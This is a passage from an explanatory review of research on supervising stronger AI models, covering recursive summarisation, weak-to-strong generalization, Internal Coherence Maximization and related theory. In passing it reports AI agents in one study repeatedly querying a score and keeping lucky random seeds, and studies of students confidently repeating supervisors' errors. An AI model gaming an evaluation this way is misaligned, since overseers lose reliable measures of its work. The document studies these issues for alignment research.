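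Judges disagreed widely, and many mistakes came from missing context. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", and no short quotation could show that the reviewer meant immature adults.

Language models have the same difficulty with novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote or compared summaries at each level without having to read the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal. The passage says that someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes the meaning clear.

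As an outside check, the researchers paid people to read 40 new books in full and rate the summaries. Ratings for whole books were well below those for any of the separate steps, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human-written summaries did, but the model's summaries were much worse on average.

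Splitting can still be better when a text is so long that a model handles it poorly all at once. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) found that a weaker model reading such a text in parts can beat a stronger one reading it in a single pass, provided the parts don't depend on each other too much.

Shin and colleagues also ran the closest recent equivalent of the 2018 experiment, applying their loop to language models. One task used questions that chain several facts, such as "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model answered the parts in order and was then trained to answer the whole question in one step, using those answers as labels. For the largest model, 65% of the labels built this way were correct in the first round, compared with 53% of its direct answers. After three rounds, its accuracy on two-step questions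 rose from 43.1% to 59.2%.

On a second task, writing chains of text-processing commands, the trained model got 83% to 94% right, depending on chain length. A model trained on its own direct answers never got above 11%. But the first model's average accuracy fell to 46% on chains made only of commands it had practised only individually.

Both comparisons use the model's own direct answers as the baseline, so they don't show how close the method comes to training on true answers. People also supplied the correct way to split every question into subquestions.

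Models that choose their own subproblems often choose badly. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) finds that 21.6% of model-generated subproblems for mathematics practice failed at least one formal check. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a single model to split tasks, solve the parts and grade the results, and reports average gains of 5.38 and 13.14 points on two benchmarks. The final outcome of each task is still checked externally, but the subtasks the model invents have no known answers. A model that misunderstands a subtask may well repeat the mistake when it grades the result.

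## Weak-to-strong generalization: a small model labels for a large one

In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model labels examples and a much larger pretrained model trains on those labels. The method relies on what the large model learned in pretraining, whereas iterated amplification tries to improve the answers that a learner trains on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, used this setup as a stand-in for a future in which people may have to supervise models that are better at a task than they are. The large models were almost always more accurate than the small ones that supervised them, but usually less accurate than they would have been with gold labels.

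### Supervisor, student and ceiling

For each task, the researchers trained three models:

1. The weak supervisor is the teacher. It is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on gold labels for half of the training examples. It then labels the other half.
2. The strong student is a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on gold labels.

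All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. To compare results across tasks, the researchers defined the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copies all of its supervisor's answers has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The measure has the same form as the benefit ratio in self-training. It becomes unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

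The student and the ceiling start from the same pretrained model, so the difference between them mostly reflects the labels, and the student does worse with its indirect labels. The student's lead over its supervisor is weaker evidence about the labels, because the student is also larger and had more pretraining.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The first set of tasks came from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned them into yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

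In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game and has to find the best next move. Students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included many games by fairly strong players, so the large models could already find good moves, and the supervisor's labels apparently made them worse at it.

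The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, with data from ChatGPT's training. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and hardly ever more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. This is the worst of the three results and the one closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences will probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

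For reward modelling, the researchers also tried fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred, before training it on the supervisor's labels. This raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling that had the same extra step. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text may have helped the student more than a weak supervisor could.

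### The confidence loss and bootstrapping

A student trained only on its supervisor's labels has to move towards them even when its own answer is better. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", w is the supervisor's, f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is the cross-entropy. This is the same as training the student on a blended label, (1 − α)w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, so f̂ is 1. Ordinary training would move the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the label is instead 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns what the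 task is from the supervisor before its own answers get much weight.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. That makes sense, because the added term is a form of pseudo-labelling by the student, with the same risk of confirmation bias, so it should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor.

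The method also uses the fact that the researchers had balanced the two answers in every dataset. They set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch became "yes". This made little difference for most tasks but helped significantly in a few cases. Someone without gold labels would have to estimate the right proportion from the supervisor's own predictions.

The researchers also tried bootstrapping, which replaces one large step with several small ones. In chess, the supervisor labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Using two intermediate models improved recovery, especially for the largest students. In early tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This fits the earlier results, since recovery had shrunk as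 the student grew only in chess.

### Replications and a search for better methods

The basic effect also occurs in models that anyone can download. A team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, used a supervisor with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 8 billion. They trained on 25 language datasets and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135). The confidence loss also had little effect in the original study when the models were roughly these sizes. Most of the other changes the EleutherAI team tried didn't help, including dropping suspicious labels and having the student relabel its own training data.

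Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, made the problem harder by removing shortcuts from the data. The supervisor had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion. On a task of choosing the better chatbot reply, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and, in five days and at a cost of about $18,000, found a method that recovered 97%.

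Gold labels helped the agents reach that figure, even though the agents never saw them. An agent could submit predictions as often as it liked and receive the PGR each time, so it could keep whatever scored well, and some agents picked out lucky random seeds. Someone supervising a superhuman model would have no such score. The best method also worked on checking mathematics and code after the researchers retuned its settings. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

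The researchers also tested another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. This method estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and relies more on the student's judgement in those cases. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they hadn't found a good way to elicit the large model's judgement, since they tried only one simple way of asking for it.

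### How much of the supervisor's error the student copies

In reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The student was learning the pattern in its supervisor's mistakes. It couldn't have been memorising individual labels, because it hadn't seen any of them twice. The same thing happened on the language tasks. When the gap was large, stopping training when accuracy peaked on gold labels, rather than on the supervisor's labels, would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points. With the confidence loss, the gain was only about 5 points, so that loss seems to prevent much of the copying of the supervisor's mistakes.

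Agreement between student and supervisor also reveals copying. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so the student repeats the supervisor's mistake on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in all three kinds of task.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them and were trained to do so in the same way. Stanton and colleagues similarly found that ordinary distillation rarely produces an exact copy of the teacher. Weak-to-strong training works in large part because the student copies the teacher imperfectly.

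The researchers then varied how easy the mistakes were to copy. They extracted many numerical features from a language model for each of several thousand science questions. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of these features, and the student was one that used more of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on gold labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it was much more accurate than those labels. When they added random flips to the supervisor's labels, the student only got back to roughly the supervisor's accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

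On the language tasks, they also built several sets of labels with deliberate mistakes at the same error rate. In one set, the labels were wrong on the longest questions, and the student learned this easy rule much faster than it learned a real supervisor's mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

A student's internal activations may contain better information than its answers show. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used gold labels to train a simple classifier on these activations. The classifier's accuracy averaged 72% on the original pretrained model and 78% after the model had trained on the supervisor's labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. So training on the supervisor's flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the activations.

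### Why failing to copy can help

Theorists have tried to explain when a student will improve on its supervisor. In an example from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), the supervisor labels reviews with two rules: those containing "incredible" are positive, and those containing "horrible" are negative. The rest get no label. A student that only counts words can copy the rules perfectly by giving all the weight to those two words, but then it learns nothing about other reviews. A student that starts from a pretrained model of sentence meaning is more accurate than the rules on the reviews they label, and reasonably accurate on the rest.

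The explanation extends the neighbour argument that Wei and colleagues made for self-training. The rules label "an incredible waste of money" as positive, but a student that copied this mistake would also get similar, correctly labelled reviews wrong. The proof by Lang and colleagues also covers examples that the supervisor leaves unlabelled. It only requires the student to treat most neighbours alike, whereas the earlier proof assumed that small changes to an example never mislead the student.

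Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure the failure to copy directly. Let g be the true value for an example, w the supervisor's prediction and s the student's. Misfit is the average squared difference between s and w that remains after training. In the ideal case, the student has come as close to the supervisor's labels as it can, and then

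E[(g − s)²] ≤ E[(g − w)²] − E[(s − w)²]

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student can fit its supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement over the supervisor.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. In it, the functions that the student could learn form a region of space that contains the truth but not the supervisor's predictions. The student is the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. If the region is convex (has no dents), the lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor meet at a right angle or wider, so the truth must be further from the supervisor than from the student. Disagreement with the supervisor therefore doesn't by itself show that the student is more accurate. A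 badly trained student also disagrees, but it isn't at the nearest point, so the inequality needs an error term that can cancel the gain.

Classifiers built from neural networks generally break the "no dents" condition. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar inequality without assuming that condition or that the student could represent the truth. The inequality holds on average over the randomness in training both models. Its error term vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. A supervisor trained on a different sample would have made partly different mistakes, and those tend to cancel in the average. The student should keep the mistakes that every such supervisor makes, because those don't cancel.

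This account also suggests why a large student helps. In a simplified regression problem, Xu and colleagues show that the error term disappears as the student grows, while the misfit stays above zero, so a large enough student beats its supervisor on average. The theory also favours students that make confident predictions, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

### Spurious correlations

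In many photo collections, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. This is a spurious correlation, and it fails for the minority of cows that stand on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out how such a minority affects the student's gain. Let *a* be its share in the supervisor's labelled data, *b* its share in the student's unlabelled data and *t* its share in the test. For an idealised regression problem with unlimited pseudo-labels, and two models that represent the background in completely different ways, the student's gain is proportional to

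(*d* − 1) + *m* · [(*t* − *a*)² − (*b* − *a*)²]

Here *d* is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the background, and *m* measures how sharply that representation separates the minority from the majority. If *a* and *b* are equal, the gain is always positive. But if the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data, the term in square brackets is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the student does worse than its supervisor whenever *m* is more than 12.5 times (*d* − 1). More pseudo-labels won't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

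The formula also predicts that balancing the student's data can backfire. If the minority makes up 10% of the supervisor's data and 50% of the test data, the term in brackets is 0.16 when the student's data also has a 10% minority, and zero when it has 50%. Experiments on four image collections showed the same pattern. In one, 5% of the birds appeared against an unusual background. When the supervisor had trained on imbalanced data, students with equally imbalanced data beat it, but their advantage shrank as the researchers raised the minority share of the students' data towards 50%. The supervisor stayed the same, so the students were getting less accurate. A likely reason is that the balanced data contained more of the photographs the supervisor labelled badly.

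The researchers recovered much of the lost performance by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss function that penalizes it less for rejecting labels it finds very unlikely. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. The remedy may not carry over to language models, because Burns and colleagues saw no benefit from the same loss function on their tasks. They also tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy.

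### Blind spots

A student can also be confidently wrong on examples where its supervisor is unsure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured this on pairs of chatbot replies in which people had preferred one. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how strongly it favoured the preferred reply. They calculated the share of the student's mistakes on which the student scored below 0.25 and the supervisor scored between 0.25 and 0.75.

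Across two datasets and four ways of training the models, the share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. The two highest figures, 45.7% and 16.2%, came from students trained by reinforcement learning. For students trained by ordinary fine-tuning, the share never exceeded 4.0%. The share was larger when the student's scores were more spread out, and the researchers suggest using the spread as an early warning. That link is partly arithmetic, since a student whose scores all stay near 0.5 can't make a confident mistake.

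Osooli and colleagues call these cases "deception", but they measured only confidence and found no evidence that the student was hiding anything. They also didn't train a student on gold labels for comparison, so better labels might have led to the same confident mistakes. They tested eight combinations and one family of models, and describe the results as exploratory.

Even perfect labels on the examples a supervisor can handle may not teach a student much about harder ones. In a separate chess experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on the test as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

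### Two differences from supervising superhuman models

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments differ from the problem they model, both of which could make the results too optimistic.

The first difference is imitation saliency, or how easily the student can predict its supervisor's answers. A superhuman model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting a small language model's mistakes, and they were able to improve because they didn't copy those mistakes.

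An extreme test suggests how much this could matter. The researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question and asked for the student's own, so the student could copy the supervisor's answer from the prompt. Average recovery with ordinary training fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although the student still recovered a substantial part of the gap on several tasks. The test probably exaggerates the danger, because a real superhuman model would have to infer the human answer instead of reading it.

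The second difference is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining text contained much human-level work on the same kinds of task, and probably questions much like those in the tests. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well from five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as from fine-tuning on gold labels. A weak supervisor then only has to indicate which task to perform, and later methods can work without one. No one has written examples of superhuman work for a model to read, so a superhuman model's best abilities may be harder to elicit.

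The researchers used photographs to check for leakage. Their supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labels 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The students were two networks pretrained on unlabeled photographs, and the researchers trained only a final classifying layer on top of each. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 58% of the gap between AlexNet and that ceiling. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 42%. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't depend on the student having seen the answers in pretraining, though people did choose the photographs that such networks learn from.

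## Labels chosen for internal coherence, compared with human labels

In weak-to-strong training, a small model's labels may do little more than show a larger model which task to perform. Wen and colleagues developed a label-free method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), that doesn't use a small model. A pretrained language model searches for a set of labels that fit together and then trains on them.

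### How the search works

The model receives a list of claims to mark true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". The search looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is called mutual predictability, and measures how well the model can guess each label from the others:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

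The researchers compute each term of the sum by putting all the other claims and their labels in the model's prompt, adding the claim xᵢ, and reading off the probability the model gives to the label yᵢ. I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and A and B can't each be better than the other. The constant α sets the balance between the sum and I(D), and starts at 50.

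Without such rules, the search can score well by giving every claim the same label, because each label is then easy to guess from the others. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, the set of trivia questions, but almost always happened on Alpaca, the set of paired chatbot replies.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
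3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rules require statements 1 and 2 to have opposite labels, and likewise 3 and 4, which leaves four possible sets. Two are odd mixtures, such as approval of both honesty and hacking tests, so the model can't easily predict one label from the other. The other two are approval of honesty and correct code, and approval of lying and hacking. Both are logically consistent, so the rules alone give no reason to favour honesty, but the model assigns the first a higher probability because of what it learned about harmlessness in pretraining. The best labels are therefore false, true, false, true.

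With thousands of claims there are far too many possible sets to try, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
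4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls during the search.

The search accepts 61% of changes that lower the score by 5 when T is 10, but less than 1% when T is 1. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape bad first guesses. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

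The search has to repair contradictions directly because the penalty alone left many of them in place. With α at 50, one contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as a 4% fall in the probability of a single label.

### Matches with gold labels, and wins over weaker ones

The table shows test accuracy for Llama 3.1 models trained or prompted with different labels. The model had 8 billion weights for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others. Each label in the last column is the majority answer from ten GPT-4o judgments of that example.

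| Task | ICM's labels | Direct labels | Source of the direct labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | Gold | 75.1% |
| Spotting false answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | Gold | 81.9% |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | One crowd worker per example | 65.2% |
| Telling which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | Gold, from the bloggers themselves | 77.0% |

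ICM nearly matched gold labels in three of these results, and on Alpaca it beat weaker labels. With the smaller Llama model, it fell moderately short of gold labels on TruthfulQA.

ICM also did better than people on the blogger task. Wen and colleagues hired five annotators, who were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They were right on only 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labelled as examples for the model, and a model prompted with those labels did much worse than one prompted with ICM's labels. The task is a reasonable stand-in for work that models do better than people, because the true answers are known even though the annotators could hardly find them, but the human labels were easy to beat because they were barely better than chance.

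### A leak, and cheaper methods that do nearly as well

The TruthfulQA result used some information from the gold labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this dataset came from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their labels matched in the key, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. Under the rule, these four answers must be either all true or all false, so a model that knows London is a capital can label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it. The information from the answer key may explain part of ICM's nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels.

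Shrivastava and colleagues then tested how much of ICM is necessary. Putting two examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many gold-labelled examples. The examples presumably help by showing the model the format and subject of the task.

Bootstrapped prompting did better. The model labels some claims without any examples, uses eight of these labelled claims as examples to label new ones, and then uses the newly labelled claims as examples in a longer prompt. With the consistency rules added, bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on labels produced in a similar way recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on gold labels. Bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples, while ICM took hours to label 256 because it runs the model on every labelled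 example each time it computes a score.

The blogger result may also depend on a poor baseline. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original study. They measured about 78% with gold labels, which leaves only about three points for any method to recover. They suspect that the wording of the original prompts partly explains the original study's lower score. Those prompts ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models predict a number instead of a word.

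They also failed to reproduce ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but someone without gold labels couldn't have known when to stop.

The match with gold labels may hold only for small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to 30,000, training on gold labels improved accuracy by around 10 points. The label-free methods they tried gained less, and most gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy. They didn't test ICM itself at this size. This pattern would be expected if a few thousand examples mostly elicit what the model already knows, while larger sets also teach it new things.

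### Equally accurate labels with random errors

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels containing random errors, and ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. This suggests that ICM's success, despite the mistakes in its labels, isn't only due to models' ability to ignore some wrong labels. ICM's labels may work better because they suit the model's own understanding of the task.

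Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated the check on questions of opinion. In two of their tasks, the model predicted how people from a given country or political party answer survey questions, and the gold label was the group's most common answer. With ICM's labels as examples, the 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 71.7% on countries and 81.9% on parties, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% with gold labels. The researchers then changed some of ICM's labels at random, keeping their accuracy within half a point but making them less coherent. Scores fell by about eight points on both tasks, and on countries the model did no better than with no examples. The differences were smaller on two other tasks, choosing and writing replies to suit particular groups.

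Both studies used the labels as examples in a prompt, which is an important limit on this check. A prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set, so random errors are less likely to cancel out. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples might narrow the difference.

The result also seems to conflict with an experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which a student learned better from labels with random errors than from a weak supervisor's equally accurate labels. The source of the mistakes may explain the difference. A weak supervisor can make mistakes that the student wouldn't have made, and the student loses accuracy by learning them. ICM's mistakes come from the student's own pretrained model, which probably tends to make them anyway.

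Training on labels chosen for internal coherence can preserve or strengthen a model's biases. If a model associates confident writing with correct answers, labels based on that association will be easy for the model to predict from each other. The labels can therefore work well as training data and still be wrong in the same way as the model.

The uneven survey results fit this concern. ICM's labels helped considerably with Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. They helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with Independents. With the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, using the labels gave worse results than using no examples on three of the four tasks. Mahbub and colleagues think the method helps least with groups that are poorly represented in the pretraining text. For such groups, human answers to the questions where the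 model was least certain helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chatbot. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, on labels that ICM chose, and then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its commercial models, and used that model's scores to train a second chatbot.

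In the first version of the study, from June 2025, Wen and colleagues reported that the unsupervised reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 72.2% for the human-supervised one. The assistant trained with the unsupervised model, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. Both assistants were far behind the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had trained for much longer on much more data and won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

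With a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsupervised assistant no longer outscored the human-supervised one. The two scored about the same on average, with the unsupervised assistant higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that the human labels are especially good for tasks with clear right answers.

The reward models show a similar change. When trained on 5,000 pairs of replies, the Claude 3.5 Haiku reward model did slightly better with ICM's labels than with human labels, but the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model did worse on average. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models did little better than chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. Training on 5,000 ICM labels did give better results than training on 512 human labels, but that advantage comes from having more data.

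Anthropic's own reward models graded both pairs of assistants, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's used in the first version and Claude 4 Opus's in the second. No person compared the replies, so the scores don't establish which assistant people would prefer.

### Coherence as regularization

Labels that fit together don't have to be true, so it is not obvious why ICM should find correct ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a partial explanation. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

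χ = Σ log₂ p(answer *n* | answers 1 to *n* − 1)

This is the log probability that the model assigns to the whole set. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but there the model predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made by picking the most likely answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one of them. The rest choose mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for fries, with 17.5% of people choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is therefore more common than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, and so the most coherent.

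A more probable set of answers also has a shorter description, since an efficient code needs about −χ bits to record it. Statisticians have long used short descriptions as a form of regularization, because a simple pattern that fits the known examples is less likely to do so by luck. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this for coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between a set's accuracy on *N* labelled examples and its accuracy overall is at most

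√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*]

With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 15 percentage points for a set that takes 20 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100.

The theorem requires labelled examples, and ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining provides the missing supervision, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of largely accurate text. They offer only a conjecture, with an informal argument, about when optimising coherence alone should work as well as optimising it together with accuracy on labelled examples. They also prove that the best model for measuring coherence is the one that best approximates the source of the true answers, which favours pretrained models. But "best" here means maximising a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case, and they haven't compared coherence with other forms of regularisation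 in practice.

One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that most false belief systems contradict the pretraining text, so the model gives them a low probability. This reply works well for mistakes that are rare in the text, but poorly for popular misconceptions or when the model can detect some other property of a claim more easily than its truth.

Too much optimisation can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a model with 1 billion weights repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school mathematics questions, each time using some of its other answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and usually came about halfway through. Picking the best round afterwards exaggerates the peak, but the gap between peak and final accuracy suggests that many runs got worse after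 it. The researchers recommend stopping early, which again requires some way to measure accuracy.

### When truth isn't the most salient feature

A feature is salient if the model readily uses it to tell examples apart. Wen and colleagues built a task around a feature that wasn't salient. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance because the model had no way to discover this personal taste. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that people still need to supply a task description or a set of principles, because the method gives limited control over the model's behaviour.

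The opposite problem, a wrong feature that is too salient, affected an earlier method called contrast-consistent search. This 2022 method follows each claim once with "yes" and once with "no", then looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Truth would separate the two versions this way, but so would any other feature that divides claims into two groups. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could instead detect whether a claim agreed with the opinion of a character in the prompt. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, contrast-consistent search scored 67% on mathematics, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, well below ICM.

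In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer methods have the same weakness. They used bootstrapped prompting as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM, along with contrast-consistent search and several other ways of reading activations. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains on correct labels for a much easier task, here deciding which of two numbers is larger. They did not test ICM itself or any fine-tuning.

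In the first experiment, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a misleading feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was presumably the most salient of the three features.

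Two other datasets had naturally occurring competing features. One contained political statements, each with unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The other contained online comments. With a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

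### Rare cases and unanswerable questions

The usual tests also have roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, whereas many real problems involve looking for something rare. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which installed malware. They measured the chance that a method would rate a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalization wasn't affected by this imbalance because its training didn't use the commands. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

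An imbalance between right and wrong training examples isn't always harmful. On mathematics solutions, the two main methods that read activations did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, which surprised the researchers. Both methods did much worse when every training solution was right.

The third challenge was to recognise questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. To measure this, the researchers calculated

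relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the mathematics and political scores. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 4 and the opinions all score close to the mathematics average, with a variance of 0.1, it is about 98%. None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%.

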